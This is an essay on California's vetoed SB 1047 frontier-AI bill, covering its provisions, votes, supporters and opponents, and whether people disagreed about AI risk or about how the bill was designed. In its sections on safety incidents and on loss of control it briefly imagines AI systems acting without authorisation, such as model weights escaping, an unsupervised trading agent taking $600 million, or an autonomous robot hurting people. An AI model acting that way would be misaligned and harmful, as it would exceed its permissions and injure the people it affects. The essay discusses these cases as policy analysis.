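# California's SB 1047: how far the dispute was about AI risk and how far about regulatory design

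## What was SB 1047, and how can a dispute over risk be told from one over design?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophes such as a mass-casualty weapon or a crippling cyberattack. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill mattered outside California because so much of the AI industry is there. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state.

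A person could take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously and still oppose SB 1047, as Newsom's veto message shows. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He vetoed the bill anyway, mainly because he objected to how it selected the models it covered. People could therefore have been disagreeing about at least two things, the risk from AI and the design of the bill. Telling these disagreements apart requires some knowledge of what the bill contained and a way to test what a given person's position depended on.

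### Which models and which harms

The version that reached the governor's desk, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model counted as covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud prices when training began. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the associated duties.

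The bill targeted models that did not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The committee's staff treated that number as a guess, since better data and architectures might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, and 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless. For that reason the bill let the state's Government Operations Agency reset the operation counts every year from 2027. The dollar floors stayed in the statute and could change only with inflation. Unless the legislature changed the law, a model that cost less than $100 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it proved, as the analysis acknowledged.

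Many duties also extended to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. They also included fine-tunes below the operations threshold, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this clause leaves the cheapest fine-tunes, the kind a hobbyist might make, as neither covered models nor derivatives. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the original covered model could still have "materially enabled" harm caused by a cheap fine-tune.

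Nearly every duty in the bill referred back to one term, "critical harm". There were four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- conduct by a largely unsupervised model that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, where the result is mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more;
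- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The fourth kind was a catch-all, and the bill did not define "mass casualties" or "materially enable", so courts would have had to interpret both terms. Three exclusions narrowed the list. The first removed harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources, so harm from a model that only repeated a chemistry textbook was not a critical harm. The second removed harms from software with a covered model built in, if the model had not materially contributed to them. The third removed harms that did not trace back to the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

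### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place against its theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats," meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers such as a state intelligence service. The developer also had to build the capability for a "full shutdown," which the press called a kill switch. This meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also noted this limit in its short summary of the bill. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether shutting down the model would itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

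The bill centred on the safety and security protocol, the developer's written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. The plan did not need state approval, but it had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. It also had to set out a testing procedure for critical-harm risk, explain how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone would later modify the model, and describe the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown. Senior staff had to answer for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the state Attorney General the full text on request.

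A second set of duties applied once the model was ready for use. The developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The prohibition therefore covered companies that used a new model only for their own internal projects, as well as those that sold access to the public.

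"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law and means doing what a careful person in the same position would have done. The standard was already part of California law. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, notes that the state's Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The bill added guidance for judging an AI developer's care. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated and managed its risks. None of these considerations was conclusive. Because of the comparison with other companies, the standard would have risen or fallen with industry practice.

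Other duties recurred for as long as the model was in use:

- From January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report.
- Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. That statement had to include an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough.
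- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, the developer had to report it to the Attorney General. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### Who would have watched the developers

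The Attorney General was the main enforcer and could sue over violations, asking a court for damages and injunctions. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty scaled to the cost of the computing used in training.

Employees were the other source of information. Under the bill, a developer could not stop a worker from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish one who did, if the worker had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's rules. The same protection covered a worker who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds and nobody had broken any law. The bill counted contractors, corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal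 channel for such reports and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

The bill also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, ask what the computing was for, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. These rules applied to clusters with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

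The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill. Each year the board would have approved or blocked the Government Operations Agency's new compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, but it would not have licensed models.

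Another part of the bill had little to do with catastrophe. It would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if the legislature later funded it. The developer duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and the whole chapter would not have applied where federal law preempted (displaced) it.

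### From introduction to veto

*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024), written for a European legal observatory, sets out the bill's chronology. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August, Wiener made substantial amendments in response to industry advice, including dropping a proposed new state regulator and a perjury penalty. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate then had to vote on the changed text, which it approved on 29 August by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

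Published vote counts differ slightly. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the Assembly vote as 49–15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the office's release on final passage, gave the Senate vote as 29–9. Both releases date from the day of the vote, and the most likely explanation is that a member or two added or changed a vote after the announcement.

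SB 1047 changed considerably between February and August, so comparing two people's opinions of it requires checking which version each had read. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April had no cost floor. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one that was. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability", and certify the answer to the state under penalty of perjury. By the June hearing, the bill had a $100 million cost floor and no longer required developers to make this determination before training.

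Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent group had organised a 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority; Economic Security California Action, which was at least as worried about the market power of a few large technology companies; and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the lists of supporters and opponents from April 2024. The supporters included AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, a number of startups and small investors, and a council of iron workers' unions. The nine opponents were all business associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. No leading AI developer was on either list under its own name. Over the summer, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most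 cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill, while OpenAI, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, came out against it.

### Two kinds of disagreement

A *risk disagreement* is a difference over how likely or how severe AI catastrophes are. A *design disagreement* is a difference over whether a given rule would reduce the risk, with what downsides, and who should make and enforce it. Most people who took a public position on SB 1047 had views on both, but a person can hold a view sincerely and strongly without basing their position on it. Someone might think that talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction, and also that only Congress should regulate AI models. If that person would oppose a state bill even after becoming convinced of the danger, their opposition does not depend on their scepticism about catastrophe. A *crux*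 is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's position on the bill.

Some arithmetic makes this more precise. Let p be the chance per year of an AI catastrophe, and L the loss if one happens. Without any rule, the expected loss per year is p × L. Suppose a rule would prevent a share e of that risk and would cost C per year, counting compliance, enforcement and whatever innovation it discourages. The expected benefit of the rule is then p × e × L, and a person who cares only about these quantities favours the rule if

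p × e × L > C.

Disagreements over risk are about p and L, while those over design are mostly about e and C. Suppose two people agree that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that the rule would cost $150 million a year. All the numbers are illustrative; nobody in the debate proposed them.

| | Yearly chance of catastrophe (p) | Share the rule prevents (e) | Expected benefit per year | Cost per year (C) | Position |
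|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10% | 1% | $100 million | $150 million | opposes |
| Person B | 1% | 20% | $200 million | $150 million | supports |

How worried people are about an AI catastrophe does not by itself determine whether they support a rule meant to prevent one. Someone who thinks catastrophe ten times as likely as another person does may still oppose the rule because they think it useless, while the other person, though fairly calm, may support it because they think it would do a lot of good for little burden.

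Swapping A's and B's estimates shows why they disagree about the bill. If they swap estimates of the risk, A, now at 1%, expects only $10 million of benefit and still opposes the bill, while B, now at 10%, expects $2 billion and still supports it. If they instead swap estimates of how well the rule works, A expects $2 billion and supports the bill, while B expects $10 million and opposes it. So although they disagree widely about the risk, their dispute over the bill is entirely about design.

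The value of p still matters to each person's position. With L and C fixed, the rule breaks even when p × e equals 0.15%. Person A would support the rule if p rose from 10% to 15%, and Person B would stop supporting it if p fell below 0.75%. So changing a belief could change one person's position even if that belief doesn't explain why they disagree with someone else. With SB 1047, we can ask both what would change a person's position and why people disagree, and the answers can differ.

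The formula leaves out a good deal, and L, the size of the loss, is the term people are least likely to agree on. Some of the bill's supporters had human extinction in mind. If Person A puts the loss at $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the expected benefit is $10 billion a year, and A supports the rule despite thinking it almost useless. But $500 million of damage was enough for a critical harm under the bill, and with a loss of that size even Person B would expect a benefit of only $1 million a year. People with very high estimates of L will support nearly any rule that has some effect, and arguments about C will seem minor to them.

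The inequality compares SB 1047 only with doing nothing. Someone could accept that the bill passed this test and still oppose it because they thought a federal law would do better and a state law would get in its way. A complete comparison would set the bill's net benefit against that of whatever would otherwise have happened, including the chance that nothing would. That comparison raises the question of who should make the rules, which is a design question even though it does not concern e or C in any simple way.

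Even so, the formula helps interpret what people said. The coalition of industry associations whose letter CalMatters quotes argued that the bill would add burdens "without commensurate gains in safety", which amounts to saying that e is low relative to C. Newsom's worry that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security" is a stronger claim about e, since false confidence could push e below zero. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was talking about C when it called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

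A favourite argument of the bill's supporters affects both C and e. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as writing into law commitments that the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. If the companies were keeping those commitments, the bill would have cost them little, so C is small, but it would also have changed little, so e is small too. The argument works best if one expects some companies to break their promises under competitive pressure, or new companies to arrive that never made any. That expectation is about how companies behave, and it is compatible with almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

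### What can count as evidence of a crux

People's stated reasons are good evidence for one explanation of their position over another only if they would have been less likely to give those reasons had the other explanation been true. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had opposed the bill, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and said that SB 1047 had "missed the mark" (CalChamber 2024). On its face this is a pure design objection. But a business group whose leaders privately thought AI catastrophe absurd could have issued the same statement, and so could one that had thought only about its members' compliance costs. The statement may well be sincere, but it does not help distinguish among these possibilities.

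Financial interests make it harder to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. In a June 2024 open letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection placed at the top of its analysis, current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that those companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A company pays its share of C directly, while most of L would fall on other people. The inequality can therefore fail for the company even when it holds for the public, which gives the company a strong reason to present its objection as one about the public interest. Large developers could also have had a selfish reason to support the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in a letter quoted by CalMatters that the bill would entrench the biggest incumbents.

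The bill's supporters had interests too. Advocacy groups that warn of catastrophe gain members and donations when the public takes the warning seriously, and a senator gains from having his name on a landmark law. A governor has to keep both voters and a major industry content, and accepting the danger while rejecting this remedy offends neither very much. These interests matter only for judging what a person's position depended on, not whether their arguments were right. The strength of an objection to a compute threshold, for example, depends on its reasoning, whoever makes it and whatever their motive.

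Better evidence comes from what people do when conditions change. The most direct evidence is a conditional offer, in which an opponent specifies in advance which changes would win their support. Everyone can later check whether the changes were made and whether the support followed. The offer is weaker evidence if the bill's author could never have accepted the changes, because the opponent then ran no risk of having to support the bill.

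Reactions to amendments test the same thing without requiring anyone to make a promise. Suppose Person A's crux is cost, and an amendment lowers C from $150 million to $80 million without making the rule less effective. The $100 million benefit now exceeds the cost, so A should switch. If A stays opposed and raises a new objection, it begins to look as though cost was not the crux, or not the only one. But amendments that lower a rule's cost usually also make it less effective, which weakens the inference. If the same amendment also halves e, A's expected benefit falls to $50 million, less than the cost, and A can consistently remain opposed. Some opponents will also have had several genuine objections, each sufficient by itself, so removing one would not change their position.

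Positions on later bills also help distinguish the two disputes, particularly when a later bill addresses the same catastrophic risks through different rules. California enacted a narrower law on frontier models in 2025. Someone who opposed SB 1047 and then backed a law based on the same concern was probably not disputing the risk. But AI models improved quickly between the two bills, and national politics changed, so a person may have switched because their estimate of p had risen or because Congress had failed to act. A switch from opposition to support within days of the August amendments would be much easier to interpret than one a year later.

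## How far did the two sides disagree about catastrophic risk?

Some of the best evidence of what people on each side believed about AI catastrophe dates from before the bill, when they had no position on it to defend. On 30 May 2023, eight months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

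Several signatories led companies that later opposed the bill. They included OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, also signed, as did James Manyika, a senior executive at its parent company. Nobody from the leadership of Meta, which also opposed the bill, had signed, as the organisers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). IT Brew singled out the absence of Yann LeCun, the company's head of AI research.

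Signing the sentence committed nobody to much, because it contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have signed it in good conscience. Altman also signed as an individual, fifteen months before his company opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. Even so, it is unlikely that OpenAI or Google opposed the bill because their leaders found the whole idea of AI catastrophe absurd. OpenAI did not take that position in 2024 either, and its letter to Wiener backed federal regulation that addressed "potential risks" (OpenAI, 2024).

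### Supporters who argued from the danger

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig made the scientific case for the bill in a letter to the governor and the legislature's leaders on 7 August 2024 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They warned that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that companies were adding to the danger by building agents that act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years rather than decades.

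The professors also answered investors who dismissed such scenarios as science fiction, arguing that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is true of damages, since a company whose models could never cause a catastrophe would never pay damages for one. But under SB 1047 it would still have had to pay for a safety protocol, tests and a yearly audit. Whether those costs were worth bearing depends on how large they were, and the professors' claim that they were small is a claim about design. Much of their letter also concerns design. They stressed that the bill had no licensing regime and let companies assess their own risks, and they responded to predictions that startups would leave the state. A week later, in a magazine article replying to Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill, Bengio (2024) likewise argued that the risks were foreseeable and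 the requirements light.

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a statement. They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories, some of whom did this work for a living, also addressed whether the rule could work, saying it was feasible for companies to test for such dangers and install reasonable safeguards.

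Axios counted around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives the figure as 113. According to a breakdown by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, cited in the Tech.co article, 37 of them worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They were a small share of those companies' workforces, and their signatures don't show what most employees thought. The signatures are some evidence of sincerity, however, because employees who publicly contradict their employer take a risk. OpenAI had until recently made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a practice it softened after a public outcry.

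Some of the same people had a further reason for wanting a law that was not about how dangerous AI is. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, as saying that he did not trust the company to follow its own safety procedures once money, power and reputation were at stake. Someone who shared his estimate of the danger but trusted the companies more could see less need for a law. The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) raises both kinds of worry, describing companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) and possibly creating systems capable of critical harms along the way.

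Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, also supported the bill, though with less enthusiasm. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, but thought California should probably pass it because of the "risk to the public" (Fortune, 2024).

### Supporters with other reasons

Many of the bill's backers had no obvious interest in biological weapons or rogue models. By June its registered supporters included the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and a California branch of the progressive network Indivisible, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women later wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it.

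The bill's three sponsors stressed different concerns in their comments after the veto, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a gamble with public safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice listed blackouts, financial disruption and biological weapons, but presented them as harms that young people would inherit. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" defending its profit margins. She did not dispute the danger, and said that voters wanted their leaders to prioritise AI safety, but her complaint was mostly about who holds power over the technology.

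Performers' support for the bill was even less closely tied to catastrophic risk. On 19 September a group of organisations asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill on disclosing the data used to train generative AI. Performers have a direct stake in what goes into that data. The letter, published by the voice actors' association NAVA (2024), opens by praising Newsom's record on women's rights and climate change. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that SB 1047 had "essentially nothing to do with" what Hollywood cared about. He attributed Hollywood's interest to wider frustration with generative AI and a wish to regulate it in any way possible.

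Lemley's explanation may be a little ungenerous. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' advocacy group, told Newsom that families were always catching up with harms that others had created, and gave social media as an example. People who drew that lesson had a reason to want early rules for AI, even if they had no opinion on how likely a model was to help someone build a weapon. They would probably have held the same position if they had come to think the catastrophes covered by the bill were more or less likely.

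### Opponents who doubted the danger

LeCun was the best-known scientist to reject the supporters' view of AI risk. He, Bengio and Hinton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so the field's most decorated researchers were split. The day after Hinton endorsed the employees' statement, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, he blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and their exaggerated faith in their own employers' lead. His settled view, as VentureBeat describes it, is that fears of existential threats are premature and could harm open research.

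This argument concerns the forecasters' judgment as well as their forecast. If people inside AI companies overrate their employers' progress, then a hundred of their signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. That is somewhat plausible, since most people who join such a company presumably expect it to succeed. The argument applies less to Hinton, who had left Google the year before, or to Bengio and Russell, who were university professors. LeCun also worked for a company that opposed the bill, so anyone who discounts the employees' testimony because of where they work should discount his too.

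Zoe Lofgren, who represents San José in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, set out the fullest sceptical case. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that his bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and cited research by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models. She also argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and did not yet have standard tests that would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm.

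Lofgren's two points are in tension. If nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, the lack of evidence of danger offers little reassurance. She could fairly reply that whoever wants to impose a legal duty bears the burden of proof, and that requiring tests nobody knows how to design will not protect anyone. But that reply is about whether the rule would work, and it would hold even if the danger were great.

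Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, calling the risks well documented. He quoted an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biology and found that in a year such tools had gone from useless to "quite good". He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons risks in their models. This was evidence of a trend in what models could do, as experts and developers judged it, rather than of harm that had already happened. Lofgren wanted present-day proof, while Wiener was extrapolating, so each could have accepted the other's facts without changing position.

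Part of Lofgren's letter suggests that her opposition to the bill depended on her doubts about the risk. On openly released models, she accepted that the dangers might turn out to justify the bill's precautions, but wrote that current evidence suggested otherwise. Stronger evidence of danger might therefore have removed that objection. On 19 August, after the bill's last major amendments, she and Anna Eshoo, another Californian Democrat in Congress, wrote to the Assembly's speaker. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the way to stop AI-assisted weapons was federal control of the physical tools needed to make them, and that a state law would barely hinder anyone set on building one. They also thought the subject should be left to Congress. Those objections do not depend on the risk being small, so convincing Lofgren of the danger would probably have weakened her opposition without ending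 it.

### Catastrophe as a distraction

Lofgren also complained that Wiener had picked the wrong risks. Misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs were already real, she wrote, and the bill largely ignored them. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo still thought the bill put speculative misuse ahead of misuse that was already happening, such as scams. In April, a writer in the San Francisco outlet 48 Hills (2024) had argued that AI would eliminate work on a huge scale and that nobody in state or federal government seemed to know what to do.

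Objections of this sort can mean either that catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve a law, or that a legislature has limited time and attention, so a bill on remote dangers crowds out bills on present ones, however real the remote dangers are. Wiener answered the second objection by noting that some 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature in August, including measures on deepfakes, election content and automated decisions. He explained that California usually handles such subjects in separate bills, whereas Congress often combines them. Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI that year, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. So SB 1047 does not seem to have displaced much legislation, though it may well have taken more than its share of public attention.

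Not everyone who feared catastrophe saw present harms as a competing concern, either. The open letter from AI company employees that opens the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis lists entrenched inequality, misinformation and human extinction together as risks. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, had also told the committee they would support the bill if Wiener amended it.

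### Where the actors stood

Most of the organised opposition, including the California Chamber of Commerce in its comment after the veto, did not say whether it thought a catastrophe was possible. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called Wiener's wish to protect Californians "laudable" but argued that his bill would fail to do so. Meta told him that it shared his goal of developing the most capable models safely but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw a role for government in reducing AI's potential risks but called this bill premature. The bill's basic flaw, according to a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, was that it regulated the development of models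 instead of their misuse.

The table sorts the main actors by what they said or signed. "Not stated" means the reasons they gave do not settle the question.

| Actor | Did they accept that frontier AI could cause catastrophe? | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | Yes, possibly within years | Supported |
| At least 113 current and former AI company employees | Yes, possibly soon | Supported |
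| Elon Musk | Yes, in general terms | Supported |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice | Yes | Sponsored |
| Economic Security California Action | Not stated; stressed corporate power | Sponsored |
| SAG-AFTRA; National Organization for Women | Not stated; their main causes lie elsewhere | Supported |
| Anthropic | Yes; its chief executive signed the 2023 statement | Opposed at first, later mildly favourable |
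| OpenAI | Yes, judging by the leaders who signed in 2023 | Opposed |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Yes, judging by the leaders who signed in 2023 | Opposed |
| Gavin Newsom | Yes | Vetoed |
| Meta | Not stated; no leader had signed by 30 May 2023 | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz; U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Not stated | Opposed |
| Yann LeCun | Doubted it, at least for the near term | Opposed |
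| Zoe Lofgren | Doubted the evidence for it | Opposed |

People who accepted the danger appear on both sides, so Newsom was not unusual in accepting it and still opposing the bill. Nobody in the table who doubted the danger backed the bill. This may mean that accepting the risk, or at least not rejecting it, was almost necessary for supporting the bill but far from sufficient. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the table covers only prominent actors and several of them did not say whether they accepted the risk.

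### Probability and timing

The participants used "risk" to cover several disagreements, and they often talked past each other about which one they were having. The disagreement about probability was the least developed, and neither the professors nor Lofgren gave a number. Two people who both put the chance of a mass-casualty event at 1% a year could describe the risk differently, one as "probable and significant enough" and the other as "hypothetical", depending on how much evidence they think a law needs.

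Timing divided people more clearly. LeCun's complaint was about near-term abilities and did not rule out dangerous systems eventually. The professors' letter also relied on the near term, predicting that the mistake of rejecting the bill would become more evident "within a year", when companies released the next generation of models. If dangerous models are decades away, legislators can wait for better tests, and a law passed in 2024 imposes costs long before it prevents anything. But waiting is risky if such models may be two years away, because legislatures need time to write rules and companies to follow them.

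Whether waiting is safe also depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. In a footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues as debunking claims that large language models show "emergent" abilities, meaning skills that appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, the chance of getting all ten right goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. A researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer would therefore see a jump, even though the model improved gradually on each step.

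This is partly good news for a regulator, since careful measurement of the steps could give warning, but it does not show that danger would grow gradually. One failed step can ruin an attempt to make a working biological weapon, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for public safety. Progress that looks steady and unremarkable in the laboratory could then become harmful quite fast.

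### Misuse and loss of control

People also meant different dangers. Some described misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and some described loss of control, in which a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. The employees' statement gave only examples of misuse. The professors mentioned both, and the bill's supporters in the Assembly committee described it as a framework for overseeing systems whose loss of control could end in human extinction.

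Wiener himself avoided arguing for the bill on the basis of extinction risk. He told Lofgren that "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus, whatever people thought of them, and described the harms that concerned him as "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". After the veto he told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed and that it was "not science fiction at all". Yet the blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account of the campaign drawn from anonymous supporters, described SB 1047 as forcing companies to reduce the risk of existential catastrophes. Opponents who thought the bill was about human extinction therefore shared that reading with some of its supporters.

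The bill's text is closer to Wiener's description. In its opening findings, the California Legislature warned that future AI, if not properly subject to human controls, could "be used to create" new threats such as weapons of mass destruction. Of the three specific kinds of critical harm, those involving weapons and cyberattacks mainly concern models as tools for attackers. Only the third directly concerns a model acting largely on its own, and a person could accept even that clause without believing that AI systems have goals or minds.

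The clause's test was whether the model's conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human". Suppose an unsupervised trading agent took $600 million from other people's accounts. A court would have had to ask whether a person who did the same thing would be guilty of theft, but it would not have had to find that the agent wanted the money.

The comparison with a human crime is imperfect, because taking money is theft only if the taker has a certain intention, and the court would have had to imagine one. The June draft explicitly provided for this. Its test was whether the conduct would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state", so the court would have assumed the missing intention for the sake of argument. The legislature dropped those words from the final version. The natural reading is still that the imagined human has the required mental state,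 but a defendant could have disputed it.

So someone who regarded talk of machine goals as confused could still have accepted every harm on the bill's list as possible. In June, committee staff also discussed harm without considering a machine's intentions. They worried that an earlier draft might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the draft excluded harms that were about as easy to cause without the model, and the robot's maker could have picked up a knife instead.

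### What studies of expert disagreement add

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people differ so widely about AI risk. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The 22 participants included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with unusually good records. Over eight weeks they read, argued and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

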